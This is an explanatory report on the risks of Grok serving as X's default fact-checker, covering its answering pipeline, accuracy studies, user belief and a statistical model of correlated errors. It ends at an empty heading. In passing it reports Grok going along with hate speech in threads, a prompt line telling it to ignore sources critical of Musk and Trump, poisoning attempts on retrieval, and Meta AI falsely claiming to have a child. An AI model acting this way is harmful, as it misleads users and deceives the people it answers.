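# The risks of one AI model becoming the fact-checker for a whole platform

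## What does it mean for one model to answer for a whole platform?

Several of the largest internet platforms have a built-in AI model that many users turn to when they want to check whether something is true. Such a model is a default model, meaning that most people reach it without choosing it. The main example here is Grok, a chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXAI) and built into X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X. X users can tag Grok's account in a reply to a post, and its answer appears in the thread for others to read. Indicator reports that in the first six months of this feature, the most common message to Grok was "@grok is this true?"

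### From the question to the verdict

Suppose a user sees a video of a bombed airport and replies by asking Grok whether it is true. The question doesn't specify the claim, which is in the post above. Grok's software has to process that post, any picture or video in it and some of the surrounding conversation, then work out which claim the user doubts, as there may be several. This input differs from thread to thread and can bias the answer. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. A statement from the @grok account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, partly blamed an instruction to follow the tone and context of the user's post. The instruction had led the bot to go along with earlier posts in the same thread, including hate speech.

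The next step is retrieval, in which a model searches for web pages or posts and bases its answer on them. X says on its help page that Grok determines whether to search public X posts and the live web. Every user gets the same search tools, but the results change by the hour.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a man posted an AI-generated video that purported to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport, and he dared doubters to ask Grok about it. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online disinformation, reports that the bot replied 312 times, sometimes confirming and denying the damage within the same minute. At first, 31 percent of the replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv. Then a Community Note appeared under the post. These notes are corrections written by X contributors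 and shown only if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. Grok began to cite it at 2:40, and 67 replies used it as evidence that the video was fake. A few replies still called the footage real. So two people who asked the same model about the same video half an hour apart could have quite different odds of a correct answer.

Retrieval can also mislead a model even when every page it finds is accurate. When asked about another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok drew on current reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded that the footage appeared to be real. The reports were factual but had no bearing on whether the clip was genuine.

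The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it reads any user's question, governs how the model handles all of this material. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes a version of the @grok bot's prompt that includes the line "You are extremely skeptical." The prompt varies little between users at any one moment, which is why small edits matter so much. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". The prompt also changes over time. xAI keeps a public copy of the @grok instructions, which is unusual in the industry, but as of September 2026 the company had last updated that copy on November 18, 2025. Either the live instructions had not changed for ten months or the public copy was out of date, and outsiders cannot easily tell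 which.

However, X also uses people's profiles, posts and past conversations to personalize Grok for them, unless they opt out. It is unclear from X's help page how much this affects Grok's public replies.

The model then writes its answer by repeatedly picking a likely next word. What counts as likely depends on training, and the trained model is the same for everyone. But chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. That randomness, along with small differences in how people asked, may explain part of why the answers about the airport video kept changing. Answers can also differ between languages. During the 2026 war in Iran, Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* described a video of falling missiles that showed signs of AI generation. In English, Grok presented it as real footage of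 Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it said the video came from Gaza and had nothing to do with Iran.

Some questions get more consistent answers. In June 2025 a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab looked at more than 170 of Grok's replies about the post and found that Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

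The user gets a short verdict, often with thin support. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sorted Grok's answers to verification requests from January and February 2026. Grok's verdict was "true" for 40 percent of the posts where they recovered an answer, "false" for 38 percent and mixed for 20 percent; it declined to judge the rest. Only 30 percent of answers named a source or gave a link. 60 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and about 10 percent offered no evidence, so a reader who wants to retrace the check usually has to start over.

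Grok's reply appears publicly under the question, usually within minutes. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) measured a median wait of 2.7 minutes in the spring of 2025, and by early 2026 Wack and Warren found a wait of 59 seconds. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, found that Grok answered only 62 percent of requests between August and November 2025, and X now limits replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Although the replies are public, half of those in *Grok in the Wild* had 20 views or fewer after two days.

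X produces a new verdict for each person who asks, rather than broadcasting one to everyone. Each verdict comes from the same trained model, system prompt and search tools, so a flaw in any of these can appear in every thread. Flaws that come from a particular conversation, the time of the request or chance tend to affect fewer threads.

### Public bot, private assistant, unasked summary

Other platforms have added their models in different ways. Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside apps such as Instagram, where people talk to it in a private chat. Google's Gemini models write summaries, called AI Overviews, that appear above many ordinary search results.

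| | Grok's replies on X | Meta AI on Instagram | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the model | X | Meta | Google |
| What triggers an answer | A user tags the bot | A user opens a chat | A user runs a search |
| Who sees the answer | Anyone who reads the thread | The user | The user |

In all three cases the company, not the user, picked the model. The cases differ in the other two rows. When an answer is public, the next person in the thread can point out that it is wrong, and researchers can collect answers by the thousand, as all the studies of Grok above did. Users also bring the model into their disputes. Mei and colleagues found that people on X call on Grok as a "truth arbiter" to settle a point that several users dispute, a role the paper contrasts with the way people use chatbots in private. Errors in private chats and search summaries leave no public trail, so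 a mistake that reaches many people one at a time could go unnoticed for longer.

AI Overviews also differ from Grok in that a person searching Google may not intend to consult an AI model but reads its answer first anyway. Someone who tags Grok has at least begun to doubt a claim and wants it checked.

These arrangements overlap somewhat. Grok also gives private answers, through a button on each post that opens an explanation in a chat window only the user sees. Meta AI, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025), reportedly posted publicly in a New York parents' group on Facebook in April 2024, saying that it had a gifted, disabled child and offering advice on schools.

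### How the fact-checkers gave way

Platforms used to rely more on human fact-checkers. In Glauser (2026), *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, the marketing scholar Cameron Martel recounts that in the late 2010s and early 2020s, Facebook and Twitter used algorithms to pick out articles that might be false and had outside fact-checking organizations verify posts. The checkers were generally accurate, but they could not keep up with the volume. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its partnership with them and adopt community notes like X's. Euronews (2025) reported that June that X had no outside fact-checking program and relied on Community Notes.

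Grok arrived during this retreat. xAI launched the chatbot in November 2023 and opened it to non-paying X users in December 2024. On March 7, 2025, Musk announced that anyone could summon it by replying to a post. That same day, a user asked "@grok is this true?" about the new feature, and Grok confirmed that it was, according to an exchange preserved by the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc.

Chopra (2025), in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, links users' turn to chatbots to platforms relying less on human fact-checkers. The timing is consistent with that link, but also with the simpler explanation that people use whatever is fast, free and one tap away.

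The change also altered who picks the claims. Professional fact-checkers choose claims based on whether they can be checked and how far they have spread, and they overwhelmingly pick false ones. Community Notes contributors also choose which posts to address, and X never displays a note whose author judges the post to be accurate. Grok answers what users ask, and it may be the only one of these systems that will publicly confirm a true post for someone who doubts it. A fair account of the risks has to weigh that benefit against them.

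### Epistemic concentration

Epistemic concentration means that a large population relies on one or very few sources to decide what is true. The term covers three conditions, which are a large share of users, a lack of alternatives and control by one party. Any of them can exist without the others, though people often confuse them.

A large share means that many people ask the same source, but not necessarily that they depend on it. Someone who tags Grok can also read a newspaper, open a different assistant or tag AskPerplexity, a rival bot that also answers questions in X threads.

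Whether people lack alternatives depends on what they can easily consult when they doubt a post, and on X that is often very little. Wack and Warren matched 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about with any Community Notes on them. Contributors had written no note on 84 percent of these posts, and only 3.3 percent displayed one. Where a note did appear, it typically came about seven hours after the first question to Grok. Until then, Grok was the only check that X itself supplied, even though fact-checking sites existed elsewhere on the web. This kind of dependence can arise even where few people ask the model, because what matters is what else they could consult.

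Control is about who can change the answers. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI executive said publicly that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company had since removed it. Even by the company's account, one person had changed the instructions behind a whole service's answers. Community Notes spreads control more widely because many contributors write and rate the notes, although X still sets the rules for displaying them. Offering users a choice of five assistants would not spread control if one company ran all five.

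When all three conditions hold, four dangers arise. The first is shared error, in which a fault in the model, its prompt or its search tools can mislead everyone who asks, whereas many separate checkers would make different mistakes. The second is outside manipulation, which becomes more rewarding because anyone who plants material that the model retrieves can reach everyone who relies on it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that bad actors are already trying this. The third is capture, in which an owner, government or other interest controls what a source says for its own ends. When people rely on a single source, only that source has to be pressured. The fourth is that other sources may weaken as people stop using and supporting them. That would also make the model's answers worse. Grok's answers about the airport video, for example, improved when human volunteers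 had written a note for it to cite.

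## How many people ask one model, how often is it right, and do they believe it?

The harm a faulty default model can do depends on how many people consult it, how often it is wrong and whether they believe it. Researchers have fairly good counts of the requests to Grok on X, but they know less about its accuracy and very little about what people do with its answers.

### Requests, repeat users and readers

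In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and its rival AskPerplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren report that a revised version of the paper, *Fact-checking using AI* (September 2026), gives a total of 1,555,275. Either total averages between 6,000 and 7,000 requests a day.

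By early 2026 the volume had probably grown. Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10 percent of the replies from January and February that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". They got 47,899 requests, which implies about 480,000 over the two months, or roughly 8,000 a day from those phrases alone. Mantzarlis (2026) writes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a fact-check every day.

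Some people who tag the bot are joking or mocking whoever wrote the post, but estimates of how many vary a lot. Renault and his coauthors excluded about 5 percent of answers as humorous. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort their sample, and it classed 24 percent of requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Most prompts to Grok don't ask it to check a claim. Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from the bot's first twelve weeks, March to May 2025. They found that 17.8 percent of prompts asked for verification and 36.6 percent for general information; much of the rest was debate, jokes and chat. More than half of the prompts were in languages other than English. Renault and his coauthors put verification at 7.6 percent. The two study periods overlap, so the difference probably comes from different definitions and languages.

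In the same sample, 76.8 percent of users appeared only once and 1.5 percent appeared five times or more. Bobek and colleagues conclude that adoption is widespread but shallow. They may be right, but the data can't really show it, because they had only a sample of Grok's replies. The counts by Renault and his coauthors imply some 22 million interactions with the two bots over eight months, so someone who tagged Grok ten times that spring could easily appear in the sample only once. The twelve weeks sampled also came right after launch, when many people were trying the feature out.

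The median reply in Bobek's sample had 44 impressions and no likes, so a typical wrong answer misleads the person who asked and perhaps a few dozen others. The damage is greater when many people ask about the same post and get the same wrong answer, as happened with some replies about the Tel Aviv airport video.

AI search summaries have a much larger audience. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), reports that 60 percent of Americans say they read AI-generated summaries of search results, while about 10 percent use chatbots to get news. But people rely on AI less when they read a summary than when they ask it whether a claim is true, and many searches are for recipes or opening hours. A Pew survey from June 2026, cited in States United's *AI and Elections*, found that the share of US adults who use chatbots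 had grown from a third in 2024 to about half, and that around one adult in four uses one every day.

A modest number of people, then, use Grok as a source. Its position is stronger on X, because so few of the posts that people ask it about display a Community Note. In the sample that Wack and Warren examined, 968 posts had a displayed note, but only 55 of them had it before someone first asked Grok about the post.

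### How closely Grok matches professional fact-checkers

To test accuracy, Renault, Mosleh and Rand had professional fact-checkers rate posts the bots had also rated. In the earlier version of their paper, which used 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched the fact-checkers' 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more often than with either bot.

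The revised version used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3, a 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. The smaller gap is weak evidence that Grok had caught up with the fact-checkers, because only 3.4 of the 8.1 points by which it shrank came from higher agreement for Grok. The other 4.7 points came from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less than before.

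The 54.5 and 57.9 percent figures measure how often Grok agrees with fact-checkers, who also make mistakes, so they are not its accuracy. Suppose that every verdict is either "true" or "false", that each fact-checker is right with probability *p*, and that mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 59.3 percent of the time, *p* is about 0.72, so even a bot that never made a mistake would agree with a fact-checker only 72 percent of the time. A bot that is right with probability *q* agrees with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and 57.9 percent agreement implies a *q* of about 0.68. With the earlier version's numbers, the same calculation gives 0.76 for the fact-checkers and 0.59 for Grok.

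These are illustrations. The bots' ratings included middle categories, and some disagreements are about whether a misleading post counts as false, which is partly a matter of judgment. The assumption that Grok and the fact-checkers make mistakes independently matters more. If they read the same news reports and accept the same errors, they will agree while both are wrong, and the agreement rate will overstate Grok's accuracy.

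In the earlier version, Renault and colleagues also put posts to versions of Grok through its API, which lets developers query a model from their own software. Those versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Something about the deployed bot may have made it worse, such as its system prompt, the surrounding thread or the search step. The API versions may also have been newer, or have answered later, when more evidence was online. Either way, results from testing Grok through the API may not apply to the Grok that X users get.

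### What a comparison with Perplexity adds

Comparing two bots on the same posts partly avoids relying on fallible human judges. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one rated a claim true and the other false. In the remaining cases, about a third, they disagreed less sharply.

The 13.6 percent figure sets a minimum for the error rate, without relying on fact-checkers' judgments. When one bot rates a claim true and the other rates it false, at least one of them is wrong, so at least 6.8 percent of the two bots' combined ratings on these posts were wrong. The real rate is higher if the bots sometimes make the same mistake, as models often do. Posts that people put to both bots may be more contested than most, so this minimum may not apply to other posts.

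Wack and Warren used a different method and found higher agreement. They gave a Perplexity search model 600 sampled requests that Grok had already answered. Among those it could resolve, Perplexity's model agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. These figures are higher partly because they exclude posts that Perplexity's model could not resolve and posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer. Of the mixed-answer claims, Perplexity's model could resolve 167 and rated 100 of them accurate, so Grok may be giving mixed answers on a fair number of posts that are basically right.

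Of all the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. This shows that Grok doesn't simply endorse or reject whatever people show it, but it doesn't measure Grok's accuracy.

Community Notes offer a further check on Grok's accuracy, and their human contributors tend to agree with it. Notes were displayed on 7.0 percent of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6 percent of those it judged true. Grok wasn't just copying the notes, since nearly all of them appeared after the first question to Grok. Of the notes displayed on posts Grok had called true, 37 percent added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. Notes are too rare, and too concentrated on false posts, to be used to calculate an error rate for Grok.

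### Why published evidence matters so much

Much of a model's accuracy depends on whether someone has already written down the answer where the model can find it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. It tested whether 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, on more than 6,000 claims. Grok was not among the models, all of which date from 2024 or early 2025.

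PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each label, precision (*P*) is how often the model was right when it used that label, and recall (*R*) is how often the model used that label when PolitiFact did. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is the average over the six labels. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score around 0.16.

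Without web search, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The test is strict, and a model that answers "Mostly false" where PolitiFact said "False" gets no credit. DeVerna and colleagues mention an older study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70 percent accuracy when it only had to choose between true and false. Versions built to reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, while Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without and rarely cited any page.

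The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and the best score rose to 0.90. The same setup scored 0.27 without the summaries, according to Stanford's write-up of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limit on these models is access to the right information rather than reasoning. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among those retrieved for about 98 percent of claims, so this part of the study largely tested whether a model could find the answer and copy it. OpenAI's search models had a similar advantage, as 44 to 59 percent of their responses linked to the PolitiFact article that settled the claim.

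That finding is still useful for judging Grok. A model can be an excellent way to deliver checks that humans have already done, but people on X mostly ask about recent posts, which humans often haven't checked yet.

### Tests on fresh claims

From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 on claims it was checking. Its reporters asked the chatbots a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. In five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication.

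Grok appears in 23 of the 33 early errors on Full Fact's list, compared with 11 for the next worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and seven for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It accepted an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real, and said a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian attack. Grok is the only model listed as wrong in ten of its 23 cases.

After Full Fact published its article, the models corrected many of their mistakes, often by citing it. The charity lists five errors that at least one model kept making, and a new one from Grok, which withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then claimed that he was not the mayor of New York.

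Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from these counts. It also picked claims that it was about to check, which were mostly false and hard to judge. At least 27 of the 33 early errors concerned pictures or video. According to Wack and Warren, 5 percent of the requests that Grok answered on X were about whether an image or video was authentic, and about 90 percent were about whether a stated claim was true. Full Fact's test therefore concentrates on questions that Grok handles badly but that make up a small part of its work. Fake footage is common in wars and attacks, though, when mistakes can be most harmful. The airport video of June 2025 was an early example. Mantzarlis lists more recent failures, including false statements about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, but adds that research suggests Grok may be more right than wrong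 at scale.

Chatbots can answer questions about fresh news accurately. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. On multiple-choice questions, Grok 4 got 95.0 percent right, second only to Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6 percent. All the chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 percent. In over 70 percent of wrong answers, the model failed to find a relevant page or relied on one about something slightly different. When it found the right page, it almost always took the right answer from it.

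This fits the PolitiFact study well. The BBC had already reported every fact in the test, so each question had a reliable published answer. The test also favored Grok, which cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses. Three of its rivals almost never cited the BBC, probably because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages. Scores fell by 16 to 17 percent when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

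The researchers added a false detail to some of the questions. Grok answered 70 percent of these correctly, the best result of the four models tested this way, while GPT-5 answered only 19 percent correctly. But Grok explicitly flagged the false detail just 59 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok often answered correctly by finding the true facts, without identifying the error in the question. A person who asks "is this true?" about a false post needs the model to identify the error.

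### Voting rules

Questions about how to vote are a good test because they have official answers, and a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote. In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models questions about voting in ten US states. In English, Grok 4.3 gave an accurate and complete answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for GPT-5.5 and 84 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked each question only once, and answers vary from run to run, but the 23-point gap between Grok and GPT-5.5 over 150 questions is too large to be due to chance. Grok scored about ten points lower in Spanish.

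Most of the shortfall across the six models came from missing details such as a deadline. About 12 percent of English answers were outdated or plainly wrong. The models did far better against misinformation. When ISD asked leading questions based on well-known election rumors, all six usually refuted them, and none endorsed one more than 4 percent of the time. People have been debunking claims about rigged voting machines for years, so the models had many rebuttals to draw on.

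Another nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, ran a larger study of AI answers about the midterms. It covered Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and others, but not Grok. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics in October contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and that 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

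*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026, for NPR) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. OpenAI and Google made similar objections to Full Fact's tests. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models and that its website debunked the same claims. These objections are reasonable, but API tests may overstate Grok's accuracy, since Renault and colleagues found the API versions more accurate than the bot on X.

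If these differences between models hold up in ordinary use, a company that chooses one model instead of another as its platform's default could triple the number of wrong answers users get about voting. Few of those users would have any reason to compare the answers with another model's.

Headline error rates depend heavily on what the testers count. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI test in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. The Forum AI study also produced a figure of 90 percent, but that included answers that failed on bias or choice of sources. Gardner's organization found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers across all its election questions.

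### Do people believe the answers?

Renault and colleagues provide the best evidence on belief, from a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 US participants. Reading fact-checks by the AI models changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies, so people do take these answers seriously, at least in a survey.

Participants' responses to fact-checks split along party lines when they knew the checks came from Grok, but not when they knew the checks came from Perplexity. On X, the people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity.

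On this evidence, the bot owned by Musk didn't slant its answers to please its users, who are mostly Republican. Both Republicans and Democrats asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers and ordinary people as judges found the same pattern.

Because trust in Grok splits by party, a fault in it would not mislead the whole public equally. People who distrust it are partly protected from its mistakes, but they may also dismiss it when it is right. If each party settles on its own bot, many people will still rely on a single source, even though the country as a whole has two.

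Wrong answers can do harm when people believe them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw political headlines along with a language model's fact-checks. The checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The model was much weaker than current ones, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often current models are wrong, but there is no obvious reason why people would now be better at spotting a mistake stated confidently.

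Surveys suggest that people who get news from chatbots know it can be wrong. According to Stanford HAI, about a third of the US adults who do so say they struggle to tell what is true, and about half say they have come across information they believed was inaccurate, which counts only the errors they noticed.

None of this was measured on X. People in an experiment read the fact-checks researchers show them, whereas someone who tags Grok has chosen to ask, already doubts the post and may be trying to win an argument. Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren could see whether anyone believed Grok's replies or went on to look elsewhere. Looking elsewhere is harder when an answer names no source, and most of Grok's don't.

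### Grok's position as X's default

Grok is the default fact-checker on X mainly because it is available there. Only a small fraction of X's users ask it to check something on any given day, but those who do rarely find another check under the post. It seems to be right more often than wrong. It does best when reliable people have already published the answer, and it has a poor record with new images. Even if only 5 percent of its answers were wrong, the roughly 480,000 requests made over two months in early 2026 would have produced about 24,000 wrong answers.

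The biggest gap in the evidence is how accurate the current bot is, as X runs it, on the posts people ask about. The comparison with fact-checkers used a 2025 model, and Full Fact and ISD tested newer ones through the API. X could easily test this and publish the results, since it holds every question and answer.

An average error rate also wouldn't show how the mistakes are distributed. It would be a nuisance if 24,000 wrong answers were each about a different post, but the same number about one fake video on the day of an attack could mislead many people in the same way.

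## Why can one shared error do more harm than many scattered ones?

If all models are right equally often, the average number of people who get a wrong answer is the same whether everyone asks one model or people use many different ones. But when everyone asks one model, they all get wrong answers about the same claims. That can be much worse than scattered errors, though for some kinds of harm it makes no difference, and for a few it is better.

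### The same mistakes, bunched or scattered

Suppose a platform's users check 1,000 claims. In case A, they all ask the same model, which is right 90 percent of the time. In case B, they split equally among nine models, each right 85 percent of the time. The nine models make mistakes independently, so knowing that one got a claim wrong doesn't help predict whether another did. Every user asks one model, gets a plain "true" or "false" and believes it.

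In case A, the model gets about 100 claims wrong, misleading every user on those and nobody on the other 900. The misled share (the fraction of users with a wrong answer) therefore averages 10 percent. In case B it averages 15 percent, because each user's model is wrong that often. The average would still be 15 percent if the nine models were identical copies that always made the same errors.

In case B, a majority gets a wrong answer only when at least five of the nine models err on the same claim. The chance that exactly *k* of them err is C(9, *k*) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models out of nine. Summing this for *k* from 5 to 9 gives 0.0056, or 0.56 percent. So the nine models give a majority the wrong answer on about six claims in 1,000, compared with 100 in 1,000 for the single model, even though the nine give 50 percent more wrong answers in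 total.

Those extra wrong answers are spread across many claims. At least one of the nine models errs on about 768 of the 1,000 claims, so on most claims some users in case B believe something false while others believe the truth. But usually only one or two models are wrong, which misleads 11 or 22 percent of users.

### How overlapping errors undo the benefit

It is optimistic to assume that models err independently. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the formula for models whose errors overlap. Suppose each of *n* models is wrong about a claim with probability *p*, and scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The misled share is the average of the *n* scores, and each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always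 err together. The average covariance between two scores is then *rp*(1 − *p*).

The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so the variance of the misled share is

[*np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*)] / *n*² = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The effective number of independent votes is how many fully independent models would carry as much information as the group. With *m* independent models the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for *m* gives

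*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies. The nine models therefore count as only 9/4.12, or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how much the misled share typically varies from claim to claim. It is 0.30 for the single model in case A. For the nine models, it is 0.12 if they err independently and 0.24 if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. A single model with 85 percent accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.36, so at equal accuracy, errors still cluster less with nine models whose errors are correlated than with one model.

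*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models correlated votes by assuming that each voter follows one opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges for themselves. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π². A correlation of 0.39 is therefore what we would see if each of the nine models copied the same hidden source on 62 percent of claims.

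The hidden source is wrong on 15 percent of claims. When it is wrong, each model is wrong with probability 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.15, or about 0.68, and at least five of the nine are wrong 88 percent of the time. When the source is right, five or more are almost never wrong at once. A majority of users therefore gets a wrong answer on about 0.15 × 0.88, or 13 percent, of claims, which is worse than the single model's 10 percent.

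Other patterns of overlap with the same correlation give different answers. If the models have no hidden source but claims vary smoothly in difficulty (following a beta distribution), the chance is about 11 percent. Bertalanič and Fortuna's shortcut, which approximates the share of misled models with a bell curve, gives 7 percent, but it probably understates the risk. For nine independent models, it gives 0.16 percent, while the exact figure is 0.56 percent.

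Real models also don't quite match the one in case A, because their answers can vary between requests, as Grok's did about the airport video. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats repeated answers from one model as separate votes. The correlation between these votes depends on how much the model's chance of error varies from claim to claim. If the model is always right on some claims and always wrong on the rest, the correlation is 1 and case A holds exactly. Otherwise, some users get the right answer by luck.

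Asking the same model again helps little, though. By Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula, taking the majority of many answers from one model can raise its accuracy by at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), where *p* is the model's accuracy and *r* is the correlation between its answers. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.8 percentage points.

### When does bunching matter?

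Some harm adds up person by person. If a model labels a fraudulent refund offer as genuine, each user who believes it loses money. Ten thousand victims of one offer lose as much as ten thousand victims of different offers of the same size. For this kind of harm, only the average loss matters, so the single, more accurate model is the better choice.

Other harms jump once the share of people who are misled passes a threshold. A bank can pay out to a few depositors who believe a false rumor about it, but if too many depositors withdraw at once, the bank fails, and those who never believed the rumor can lose money too. A false claim about a vaccine does limited damage while few parents believe it, but once vaccination falls below a certain rate, outbreaks can spread to people who could not have the vaccine.

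Suppose a candidate leads an election by 52 percent to 48, and a false claim makes one in 20 of the people who believe it switch from the leader to the rival. The lead disappears if 2 percent of all voters switch, so the claim reaches the threshold when it misleads 40 percent of voters.

The table shows how often the misled share passes various thresholds. The last column uses the hidden-source model, with a correlation of 0.39.

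| Misled share | One model, right 90% of the time | Nine independent models, right 85% | Nine overlapping models, right 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 10% of claims | 77% | 50% |
| More than 20% | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| More than 30% | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| More than 40% | 10% | 3.4% | 15% |
| More than 50% | 10% | 0.56% | 13% |
| More than 70% | 10% | 0.005% | 6% |

In the election example, a mistake by the single model could change the result on 10 percent of such claims, compared with 3.4 percent for the nine independent models. But the single model is safer when harm requires only a small share of people to be wrong. If a bank fails once a tenth of its depositors panic, nine independent models are far more dangerous than one, because for most rumors at least one of the nine is wrong. Variety protects against harm that requires many people to be wrong at once, and the nine overlapping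 models do better than the single one only when the required share is above about two-thirds.

Bank regulators face a similar problem. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* studies how the assets that individual banks want to hold can conflict with the distribution of assets across banks that keeps the whole system most stable. A bank makes itself safer by diversifying, but if many banks diversify in the same way, they are exposed to the same losses and may fail together. A regulator who cares most about avoiding many failures at once would want banks to hold different mixes of assets.

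These calculations assume that everyone asks the model. If only a tenth of the public does, its worst mistake can directly mislead at most that tenth, and it can't reach a threshold of 40 percent unless the error also spreads in other ways. Far too few people ask Grok for fact-checks for it to mislead a national majority directly, though AI search summaries might. An error would need to mislead fewer people to affect a single bank or a close local race.

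### The case for one better model

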